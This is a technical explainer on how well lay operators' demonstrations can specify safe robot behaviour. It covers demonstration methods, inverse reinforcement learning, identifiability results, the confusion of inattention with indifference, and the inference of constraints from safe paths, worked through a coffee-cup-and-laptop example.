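# How well can lay operators' demonstrations specify safe robot behaviour?

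## What a demonstration is asked to specify

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming robots by example. A person performs a task, sensors record the performance, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour the robot can produce on its own. Without it, an engineer has to write out the motions in code or state the task as an optimisation problem, and both take expertise that most people who live or work near robots do not have. In *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) see much of the method's appeal in tasks where people can show good behaviour but struggle to write it down. They give the example of driving a car, which is straightforward to demonstrate even though it is very hard to write a formula that scores everything about good driving.

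A demonstration takes the place of a specification. An engineer who programs a robot arm writes down where the arm should end up, how fast it may move, and what it must avoid. When a person demonstrates the task instead, all of that has to come from the recordings or from somebody who adds it later.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a case that illustrates most of the difficulty in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table with a laptop on it. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. They do care about the laptop, but controlling tilt, collisions and distance at once is hard. Later, working alone, the robot reliably keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. It is impossible to tell from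 the recordings whether the person didn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the rest of the task to control the distance.

### Moving the arm, steering it, filming a person

In kinesthetic teaching, a person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task. Sensors in the joints record angles and torques, so nobody has to translate human movements into robot movements. People need little training to teach this way, but the recordings often need smoothing. Ravichandar and colleagues note that the method suits arms far better than legged robots or robotic hands.

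In teleoperation, the person steers the robot from a distance with a device such as a joystick or virtual-reality headset. This works even on robots that nobody could move by hand, but the person has to learn the interface. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot three small manipulation tasks. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took them about 24 seconds on average when they moved the arm by hand, and more than a minute with a joystick or tracked hand gestures. Most participants in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) preferred moving the arm by hand for a single task, but most said they would use teleoperation to collect data on a large scale.

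The person can also do the task with their own body while a camera or a motion-capture suit records it, which roboticists call passive observation. This method is the easiest for the demonstrator, but its recordings are the hardest for an algorithm to learn from. Human and robot arms look different and bend differently, and *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives these differences as the reason simple imitation of human video fails. Video also captures motion better than force. In *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024) point out that copying the motion is not enough for a task such as pushing a peg into a tight hole, because the robot also has to learn how hard to press.

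Whichever method the person uses, the recording holds positions, images and sometimes forces. It does not hold their reasons for moving that way.

### Policies, rewards and constraints

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the coffee task, it consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and anyone sitting nearby. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning a joint by a few degrees. A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the sequence of states from start to finish, so each recorded demonstration yields one trajectory. In Merker and colleagues' simulated version of the coffee task, a trajectory has 21 points, each consisting of 109 numbers.

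The most direct thing a robot can learn from demonstrations is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state. Imitation learning in the narrow sense, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions without representing why the person chose them. Ravichandar and colleagues warn that if some demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, a policy that allows only one action per state may average the two and drive into the obstacle, even though every demonstration avoided it.

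Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person was trying to do well by some *reward function*, a numerical score of outcomes that represents what the person wants, and infers that function from their behaviour. The score is calculated from *features*, measurable aspects of the behaviour that may matter to someone. Merker and colleagues use four for the coffee task: the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, the horizontal distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. Features can be subtler than a distance, such as the one for personal space in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which is designed to keep the gripper further from the front of a person than from their sides.

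The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With $\phi(s)$ for the list of feature values in state $s$ and $\theta$ for the list of weights, this reads

$$R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s),$$

and the reward of a whole trajectory, $R(\tau) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$, is the sum over its states. The weights work as exchange rates. If a unit of uprightness has weight 3 and a unit of distance from the laptop has weight 1, the robot will give up a unit of uprightness whenever that buys more than three units of distance.

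People do not perform perfectly by their own standards, so most IRL methods need a model of human error. The usual one, the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model, assumes that people choose better trajectories more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. In symbols,

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp(\beta R(\tau)),$$

which means that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, scaled so that the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person does what they prefer. At $\beta = 0$ they act at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity they become a perfect optimiser, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain. In between, if one route across the table scores a point more than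 another, $\beta = 1$ makes the better route about 2.7 times as likely and $\beta = 3$ about 20 times. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories probable.

Even a good demonstrator's demonstrations may not specify what the robot should do, for two reasons. First, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which raises the question of *identifiability*, or whether even unlimited data of this kind would single out one of them. Second, the algorithm can only weigh the features it has. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants cups held close to the table when the robot has no feature for height above the table. No choice of weights can then represent that preference, however clearly the person demonstrates it.

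Demonstrations can also specify a third thing, a *constraint*, which limits what the robot may do. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that for many tasks a reward function is not enough, even if it explains the demonstrations well, because the robot also needs to know the limits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write a constraint as a limit on expected cost. The robot maximises its expected reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] \le \epsilon$, where $c(\tau)$ is the cost of a run $\tau$. Setting $\epsilon$ to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, gives a hard constraint, which every run must satisfy. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a soft constraint, under which some runs may exceed $\epsilon$ as long as the average does not.

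The algorithm infers forbidden regions from detours. Suppose the person's known goal is to take the shortest route, but they go the long way round. Something must have ruled out the shorter route, so the algorithm marks the region they avoided as forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) applies the same reasoning to robot trajectories: any path that scores better than the demonstrated one on the known objective and breaks no known rule must break an unknown one. Both versions must be given the person's objective in advance.

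### Goal, trade-offs and limits

Demonstrations that replace a written specification have to convey three kinds of information. The first is the goal, such as getting a cup to the other side with the coffee still in it. The second is the trade-offs, such as how much longer a route may be to keep the cup a few centimetres farther from a laptop. The third is the safety limits, such as never passing over the keyboard or swinging a hot cup towards somebody's face.

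Trade-offs and hard limits look alike in a recording, since both appear as distance kept, but they have different effects on what the robot does. With a linear reward, the robot will move closer to the laptop if the gain elsewhere is large enough, however heavily distance is weighted, whereas a hard limit keeps it away regardless of the gain.

Demonstrations can all achieve the goal and still leave the limits on the robot's behaviour unspecified. Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations, all ten deliver a full cup of coffee, and the gap between cup and laptop ranges from 12 to 40 centimetres. The person might have no concern for the laptop, might treat 10 centimetres as an absolute minimum, or might have a minimum of 30 but have lost track of it a few times while watching the coffee. Each possibility implies a different specification, but a robot built to any of the three could pass a test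 that checks only whether the cup arrived.

The distance to the laptop is an *underspecified feature* here, meaning that it matters to the person but the demonstrations carry little information about it. Divided attention is one cause, and the set-up can be another. Merker and colleagues observe that a demonstrator who only meets an obstacle at the edge of the workspace cannot show how to deal with it in the middle.

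Task success and safety are thus separate measurements, and experiments mostly report success. Vanc and colleagues combined the two in a single success rate. They counted a replayed demonstration as successful when it reached the goal, for instance when the peg dropped into the bowl or the cable went round at least twice. They judged about 4 per cent of their 168 demonstrations (roughly seven) unsafe, because replaying them could damage the equipment, and counted those as failures. Their success rates, which run from 49 to 99 per cent depending on task and method, therefore don't distinguish a fumbled peg from a motion that might have broken the robot. A risky motion that reached the goal would count as a success if nobody flagged it.

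### Who the lay operator is

A *lay operator*, or novice, is a demonstrator without training in robotics or in the safety of the task. The literature usually defines novices by their lack of robotics training alone, and none of the following descriptions mentions what the person knows about hazards. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz) describes non-expert teachers as domain experts who are not robotics experts. *Democratizing robot learning* (Sakr, 2025) describes novices as users without a robotics or programming background. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) reviews 45 papers on systems that let ordinary users program robots. Some of these systems serve specialists such as healthcare and factory workers, who know their own field but tend to have little or no background in robotics. Others serve children, elderly adults, caregivers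 or shop staff.

That omission matters because a demonstrator can lack robot skill, task knowledge or safety knowledge. A nurse who has never touched a robot arm lacks robot skill, but knows how to hand over a hot drink and which patients might suddenly grab for it. A robotics student may move the arm well but lack task knowledge, knowing nothing about nursing. A person at home may know how to serve coffee and learn to move the arm well in an afternoon, but not realise that the robot's elbow sweeps over the shelf behind it while everybody watches the cup. This person lacks safety knowledge and has a *blind spot*, a hazard or situation that the demonstrator did not notice, show or know of.

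A demonstrator's lack of skill with the robot tends to leave traces. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, the most common replay failures were handling errors such as slipped grasps and poor alignment, and the participants had mostly understood the goal. Researchers can also measure low *consistency*, meaning that a person performs the same task differently from one trial to the next, before training a robot, and Sakr uses it to filter out poor demonstrations. A blind spot may leave no trace, because the recording can still be smooth, consistent and successful.

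Studies also differ in which of the three their participants lack. The twelve people in the user study by Merker and colleagues rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and the researchers told them all four objectives in advance, including staying away from electronics and people. Their demonstrations are good evidence about divided attention but no evidence about whether an uninstructed person would have thought of the laptop.

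### Why non-experts teach robots

The first reason to use lay operators' demonstrations is that robots work in factories, warehouses, shops and homes, and Ajaykumar and colleagues argue that engineers cannot program them in advance for every setting without giving up flexibility. Remote control also allows crowds of people to give demonstrations without being near the robot. Lay demonstrations could save money too. Manufacturers are moving from long runs of one product to small batches of many, according to Barekatain and colleagues, and each change of product would otherwise mean more work for a robotics specialist.

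The remaining reason would hold even if there were more engineers, because users are the authority on what they want. The designer of a household robot may not know how the people in a particular home would like it to treat their belongings, as Bobu and colleagues note. If someone minds a scratched table more than a splashed laptop, no expert can correct them. That authority doesn't extend to facts about what the robot's arm can hit or what hot coffee does to skin.

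The hope is that demonstrations of good behaviour also teach safety. A person who carries a cup carefully shows care without having to describe it, and Ravichandar and colleagues say that learning from demonstration picks up a task's constraints and requirements implicitly. They list "safe learning" among its strengths because demonstrations encourage a robot to stay in regions that a competent person has already visited, whereas learning by trial and error requires exploration. They add that methods for learning trajectories typically need fewer than ten demonstrations, and that several methods can report how uncertain they are in different situations. Barekatain and colleagues go further and hold that non-experts can teach a robot without any knowledge of robotics.

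One reason to doubt that lay operators' demonstrations can specify safe behaviour is that methods for learning from demonstrations commonly assume an expert who performs optimally. Ravichandar and colleagues say this assumption may fail with novices and with crowdsourced data. If most or all of the demonstrations are poor, they think learning may not be feasible without some other source of information about quality. Barekatain and colleagues note that where a robot shares its workspace with people, the teacher must teach it safety strategies as well as the task. The teacher therefore has to know such strategies. Safe limits also vary with conditions. In Liu and colleagues' example, the safe gap between merging cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, so a driver who demonstrated only on dry roads would not have shown what gap to keep in rain.

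## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about a person's goal

A robot that watched the same person carry coffee across the same table forever, through perfect sensors, would learn exactly what the person does in every situation that comes up. It still would not know what the person wants, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A group of theorems shows how much about the goal remains undetermined. They assume unlimited data and apply to every algorithm that makes the same assumptions about people, so neither more recordings nor a better algorithm would remove the ambiguity under those assumptions.

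### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The extreme case is a reward function that gives every outcome the same score. Every behaviour is then optimal, including the one the robot has just recorded. When Ng and Russell first stated the IRL problem formally in 2000, they acknowledged that one behaviour can have many explanations. An algorithm can rule out the constant reward by looking for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives, but more plausible rewards also fit the behaviour.

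Many of them come from *potential shaping*. Most of this theory lets people care less about later rewards than about earlier ones: a *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting. Now pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

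Let $\Phi$ be 10 when the cup is right beside the laptop and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving the cup in beside the laptop now adds 9 points, and moving it away subtracts 10. If the cup moves away on the next step, that loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, which cancels the gain. If the cup stays longer, each extra step subtracts 1 point, and the discounted total is still zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment. A person with the shaped reward would therefore behave exactly as before, even though someone reading that reward might think the person likes putting coffee next to laptops.

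When outcomes depend on chance, a different set of changes to the reward function leaves behaviour the same. Suppose a wobbly tray spills the coffee half the time. One reward function subtracts 2 points for a spill, and another subtracts 2 points when the coffee stays in the cup. Using the tray loses 1 point on average under either function, so people with these opposite attitudes to spilling would use it equally often.

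Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a person's behaviour. If the person always acts optimally, recordings show which actions are best in each state but not how much worse the others are. The penalty for a spill could be 1 point or 1,000, as long as avoiding the spill is best. The reward is even less constrained in states the person never enters, where the main restriction is that it must not make going there better than what the person did. Someone who never spills coffee on a laptop doesn't show what to do once the laptop is wet, so rewards that fit everything this person did can still differ on which action is best then.

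This ambiguity often doesn't matter. If every candidate reward leads to the same behaviour, a robot that only repeats the task on the same table can use any of them. But the choice can matter when the environment changes. If someone replaces the wobbly tray with one that spills once in ten uses, the first reward function deducts an average of 0.2 points per use and the second deducts 1.8. A robot with the second would go back to the old tray. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward could assign them almost any value. They add that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the state that follows an action.

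### What mistakes and changed surroundings add

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, whose choices show only which option is better. Under the noisily rational model, a robot that knows $\beta$ can infer how much better one option is than another from how often the person chooses each.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is known, behaviour determines the reward function except for potential shaping and the redistribution of rewards across chance outcomes. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment. (Their proofs apply the exponential formula to single actions, scored by the total reward still obtainable afterwards, whereas Merker and colleagues apply it to whole trajectories.) The result holds only if people's mistakes follow the exponential formula, since many other kinds of error don't reveal how much better one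 option is than another.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is left over. They study a person who values some randomness in their own choices, which leads to an exponential formula much like the noisily rational one. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for how often the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that $s'$ follows, and $\lambda$ for the amount of randomness, which plays the part of $1/\beta$. Every reward function that explains the behaviour then has the form

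$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, meaning everything the person can expect from there on. Any choice of $v$ gives a valid explanation. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four frequencies in each state have to add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one per state. The underlying problem is that behaviour mixes immediate rewards with prospects. A person may walk down a corridor because they like the corridor or because of the room at the end.

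Watching the person in a second environment can separate the two. Cao and colleagues compare two sets of behaviour produced by the same reward function, but with different discount rates or in environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the unknown reward and leaves 400 linear equations for 200 unknown state values. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. If the settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the reward.

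A deadline can also make it possible to infer a person's rewards from their behaviour in a single environment, provided the robot knows what the final state is worth and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied states. Just before the deadline, there is little future reward left to consider, so the person's choices reveal the immediate rewards.

For the coffee task, this would mean demonstrating with both an open and a lidded cup, or with both a steady and a slippery gripper, while keeping the same goals. The robot would also need a model of how the cup and gripper behave in each case. Ten demonstrations at one table with one cup don't provide this variety.

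### Preferences and irrationality

All these results assume that the robot knows how the person turns wishes into actions, whether perfectly or with a certain kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which converts a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The robot sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

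For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The person with the coffee may want to protect the laptop but be clumsy, may be skilful but not care about the laptop, or may want to soak it but be very bad at doing so. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, since a suitable planner exists for whatever they do there. A robot that acts on its best guess also has no guarantee of avoiding a very bad outcome, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

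Armstrong and Mindermann show in three steps that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. Scientists use this preference to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit their data, and it seems to count against contrived explanations such as "wants to soak the laptop but always fails". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together.

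1. Any explanation already contains the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some useless explanations are barely longer than that description. One is a person who wants nothing and would act this way whatever they wanted. Another is a person who gets a point for each action they happen to take and always grabs the next point.
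3. Take the true explanation and put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The new person wants the opposite and systematically pursues the opposite of what they want, so they behave identically. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length.

They also argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to record how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, and program length depends somewhat on the programming language. The minus-sign argument needs only a language in which flipping two signs adds little to a program's length, and it is enough on its own to show that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

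But we can start with some assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and they hope that a few of these would let a robot infer the rest.

A theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes only that, in every situation, people try each action at least occasionally and take the best one more often than any other. They need not follow the exponential formula or make their errors in any particular pattern. Under this assumption, an algorithm that wrongly assumes the exponential formula will still learn a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, given enough data and a correct model of the surroundings. The theorem does not cover the would-be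 laptop soaker, because it requires a person's most frequent action to be their best one.

The theorem is a strong reply to the claim that behaviour reveals nothing, though it recovers less than a safe robot needs. It recovers the best policy in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, but not the size of the trade-offs, which the robot needs when conditions change. Its assumption also fails for the errors that matter most here. If a lay operator usually swings the robot's elbow over the shelf because they are watching the cup, the mistake is their most frequent action, and the algorithm will treat it as a preference.

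Another option is to learn the person's biases from data, but this is difficult. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps and met significant practical challenges.

### Inattention looks like indifference

The same ambiguity appears in a single feature of the coffee task, with no exotic planners. Merker and colleagues replace the single $\beta$ of the noisily rational model with a separate one for each feature:

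$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about feature $i$, and $\beta_i$, which cannot be negative, is how reliably their demonstrations reflect it. The two appear only as a product, $w_i = \beta_i\theta_i$, so the probability of every trajectory depends only on these products, as does the sum that scales the probabilities to add up to one. Two people with the same $w_i$ for every feature are therefore equally likely to produce any given set of demonstrations. Unlimited demonstrations would determine $w_i$, but not $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ separately.

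Take a choice between a path near the laptop and a path one unit farther away, with everything else equal. The probability of the far path is

$$P(\text{far}) = \frac{e^{\beta\theta}}{e^{\beta\theta} + 1}.$$

| Attention $\beta$ | Concern $\theta$ | Product | Chooses the far path | Would give up for the far path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 73% | up to 5 points |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% | up to 0.2 points |
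| 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% | up to 5 points |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | up to 0.2 points |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | nothing |

One person cares a great deal but pays little attention, while another pays close attention but hardly cares. Both take the far path on 73 trips out of 100. A person who pays no attention takes it on 50 per cent of trips, whatever they care about, and so does an attentive person who doesn't care at all. The choice of path therefore doesn't show whether someone is inattentive or indifferent.

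The difference matters when the robot has to trade distance against something else. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for every feature infers a distance weight of 1 for both of the first two people. If the far path loses 2 points through spilled coffee, the robot takes the near path, although the first person would have given up as many as 5 points to protect the laptop. If the far path loses half a point, the robot takes it, although the second person would not give up that much. For the people at 50 per cent, the robot learns a weight of zero and takes the near path for any gain, however small.

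A single wrong $\beta$ for the whole person would do much less harm. It multiplies every weight by the same number, so the exchange rates between features stay the same. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, it is the only error in the noisily rational model that still lets the learner rank all policies correctly. Attention that differs between features changes the exchange rates. It also can't be detected from a poor fit, because a uniformly attentive person with different preferences would behave in exactly the same way.

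Under this model, behaviour shows the direction of a person's preference but not its strength, as long as the person gives the hazard some attention. Because $\beta_i$ cannot be negative, a person who chooses the far path 73 per cent of the time must prefer more distance to less. If a lay operator has never noticed a hazard, $\beta_i$ is zero and their behaviour does not show even the direction.

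Small data sets make a person's goal even harder to infer. Someone who takes the far path 73 per cent of the time has about a one in ten chance of taking it five times or fewer in ten trips, and would then look no more concerned than someone who chose at random.

Neglecting a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When Merker and colleagues simulated people who ignored the cup's height above the table, the learned reward scored well from the start. They suggest that a trajectory that does well on the other three features can happen to do well on height too. Whether this happens depends on the layout. To find out whether someone is inattentive or indifferent to a feature, their robot asks the person, which adds information from outside the original demonstrations.

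### When the model of the person is wrong

Every IRL algorithm assumes a model of how people act, and every such model is partly wrong. People often avoid risks that are worth taking on average, and they don't discount the future at the fixed rate that most algorithms use. A demonstrator who exaggerates a movement to teach it also violates the model, which assumes that people simply act on their goals. The practical question is whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

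Skalse and Abate gave a partial answer in 2022. An algorithm that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. One that uses the noisily rational model tolerates more error, as long as it has the right discount rate and correctly predicts the effects of actions. If either is wrong, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to learn the right optimal behaviour. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still produce a nearly correct reward.

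Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), gives little support to that hope. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other. They prove that if the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5, which they call very large.

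A small error in the discount factor can have a large effect under potential shaping. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 10 beside the laptop, the bonus of 9 for moving in and the later penalty cancel. If the person's real discount factor is 0.95, the penalty is worth 9.5, so every brief visit to the laptop loses half a point. Potentials can be any size, and with a potential of 1,000 the same error produces a loss of 50 points that has nothing to do with what the person wants. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.05 is easy to make.

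Another of their theorems shows that, for a broad class of models including the noisily rational one, even tiny errors in the observed behaviour can allow a learned reward that is almost the reverse of the true one. Such errors can come from estimating frequencies from a limited number of demonstrations. For example, two people who choose the far path 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but the first prefers distance and the second prefers closeness. A person who is concerned but pays very little attention will also choose each path about half the time.

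These worst-case results show that some reward functions would lead the algorithm badly astray, but not how often lay operators have such reward functions. Skalse and Abate also point out that the problem can be avoided by restricting the algorithm to a small family of rewards that excludes the troublesome ones. A robot that weighs only four features is already restricted in this way and cannot express most shaped rewards. However, the family must still contain what the person wants. The robot that Bobu and colleagues describe fails this requirement because it has no feature for height above the table.

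An algorithm can also be wrong about what the person could have done. IRL compares the demonstrated path with the alternatives, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which using the wrong set of alternatives was catastrophic in some cases. This error is likely with lay operators. If a robot arm is too stiff for someone to push round the far side of the laptop, they take the near path because they aren't strong enough to take the far one. An algorithm that counts the far path as available will infer that they don't mind passing close to the laptop.

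If a robot models human error correctly, however, the errors can help it infer the person's goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and gave the robot the right model of each. In all three environments, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better reward inference than rational behaviour did, contrary to what they had expected. They also proved that some irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

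A short-sighted person's choices can reveal more about what they value than a far-sighted person's, if the robot watching knows how short-sighted they are. Suppose lunch at the end of a corridor is worth 10 points, and anyone who stops at a snack table on the way misses it. A far-sighted person walks past whether the snacks are worth 2 points or 5, so watching them doesn't show which. A short-sighted person for whom the distant lunch feels like only 4 points walks past if the snacks are worth 2 but stops if they are worth 5, so the robot can tell the two cases apart.

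Chan and colleagues find this encouraging, since learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. But they also found that a wrong model of that irrationality can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. The main problem with lay operators, then, is that the robot has to know what kind of mistakes they make, not that they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the robot cannot learn this from the demonstrations alone.

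### Random noise and systematic bias

More demonstrations correct some human errors but not others. Random noise averages out. Suppose a person wants to keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop, but their hand wobbles, so the gap is typically off by 8 centimetres in either direction. The average of ten demonstrations will typically be off by about 2.5 centimetres, and the average of a hundred by less than one.

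Now suppose the person steers the arm through a camera that makes the gap look 12 centimetres wider than it is. They aim for 30 centimetres and keep 18 every time. Even a million demonstrations would show only that they keep 18 centimetres, not that they want 30. Adding more people helps only if their errors differ, and everybody who uses that camera makes the same one. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that much human error is systematic. An algorithm that models error only as random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake.

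Inattention produces behaviour that looks like random noise, with the gap to the laptop varying from trip to trip. But more trips do not average it out of the learned reward, because they only improve the estimate of $\beta_i\theta_i$, the product of attention and weight. If $\beta_i = 0.2$ and $\theta_i = 5$, a learner that assumes full attention ($\beta_i = 1$) converges to a weight of 1, however many trips it observes.

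Inattention leaves a wide spread in the demonstrations, which a robot can treat as a reason to ask, but a consistent bias can be mistaken for care. The detection method of Merker and colleagues treats low variation in a feature as a sign that the person was attending to it. If someone meant to keep 30 centimetres away but steadily kept 18, the distance would probably pass as well specified and the robot would have no reason to ask about it. Finding that error takes information that no recording of the person's movements contains, such as a reading from a tape measure on the table or the person's statement of the distance they intended.

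## Theory: what safe demonstrations can reveal about limits

Every state in a careful person's recordings is safe, so the recordings contain no examples of states the robot must avoid. For example, recordings of someone who never spills coffee don't show how far a cup can tilt before it spills.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* counts the possibilities that safe demonstrations leave open on a map of 25 squares, some of them forbidden. Before any demonstration, there are $2^{25}$ possible sets of forbidden squares, about 33.5 million. Four safe walks show that every square they cross is allowed, which leaves eight squares undetermined and 256 possible sets. The paper's method also uses the detours in those walks, which reduces the 256 sets to three.

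### Inferring danger from cheaper paths

The method turns the earlier reasoning about detours, that any cheaper path must break an unknown rule, into four steps. It assumes that the person took the cheapest safe path (for instance, the shortest), and it needs to know how the robot can move:

1. Generate many paths that are cheaper than the demonstration, have the same start and end, and obey the robot's physics. The algorithm starts from one such path, shifts it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it still qualifies, and repeats.
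2. Label the paths. Every square on a demonstrated path is safe. Every cheaper path contains at least one unsafe square, although the label doesn't show which one.
3. Find a map that agrees with all the labels. If $O_i$ is 1 for an unsafe square and 0 for a safe one, the map must satisfy
$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cheaper path}} O_i \ge 1.$$
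4. Declare each remaining square safe in turn and look for a map that still agrees. If there is none, the square is certainly unsafe.

A more efficient path through thirty unknown squares reveals very little, because any of the thirty could be the unsafe one. The algorithm therefore also tries changing only short pieces of a demonstration. If the new path differs from the safe one in a single square, that square must be unsafe.

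This also determines which part of a hazard the robot can learn. A point can be identified as unsafe with certainty only if every other point on some more efficient path is known to be safe, so the robot must be able to reach it from safe ground in one time step. The paper proves that all such points lie in the outer shell of the forbidden region, no deeper than the robot can travel in one step. With continuous recordings, the shell shrinks to the boundary.

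A robot that starts outside the region wouldn't need to know the interior if the shell were complete, but the shell usually has gaps. When the cost is path length, the method can't prove that any point next to a long straight edge is unsafe, because no shorter path enters the region at just one point. On the 25-square map, two squares remain in doubt for a similar reason, because every lower-cost path that crosses one also crosses the other. At least one of them must be unsafe, which leaves three candidates for the unsafe set: the first square, the second, or both.

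The paper calls its set of certainly unsafe squares conservative because, under the paper's conditions, the set contains no safe squares. For a robot carrying hot coffee, this is the wrong kind of caution, because the set can omit much of the real hazard. In the experiments, it tended to significantly underestimate the unsafe area. Adding the assumption that neighbouring squares tend to be alike filled many of the gaps, but without any guarantee.

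Demonstrations can reveal more when the limit concerns a feature such as slope. In one simulation, a wheeled robot slips on slopes of 0.05 or more, and the algorithm recovered that limit exactly from a single safe path over hilly ground. Unlike a map of forbidden squares, a slope limit also applies to hills the robot has never seen. But someone had to specify slope as the relevant feature.

### A 12-metre detour

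Suppose the straight route to a goal is 10 metres long, but the person takes a 12-metre route instead. If they always take the shortest safe route, every route under 12 metres that the robot could follow must be unsafe. If their routes may be up to a fraction $\delta$ longer than the shortest safe one, the shortest safe route could be as short as $12/(1+\delta)$ metres, so only routes shorter than that are certainly unsafe.

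The table's last column shows what this means for routes that run straight to a turning point beside the midpoint, then straight to the goal.

| Possible excess over the best safe route | Routes shown to be unsafe | Turning points ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | under 12 m | up to 3.3 m to the side |
| 10% | under 10.9 m | up to 2.2 m |
| 15% | under 10.4 m | up to 1.5 m |
| 20% | under 10 m | none |
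| 25% | under 9.6 m | none |

A person who is 20 per cent inefficient could walk 12 metres across an empty room, so they might have had no reason for the detour. Demonstrations reveal a hazard only if avoiding it adds more to the route than the person's ordinary inefficiency might.

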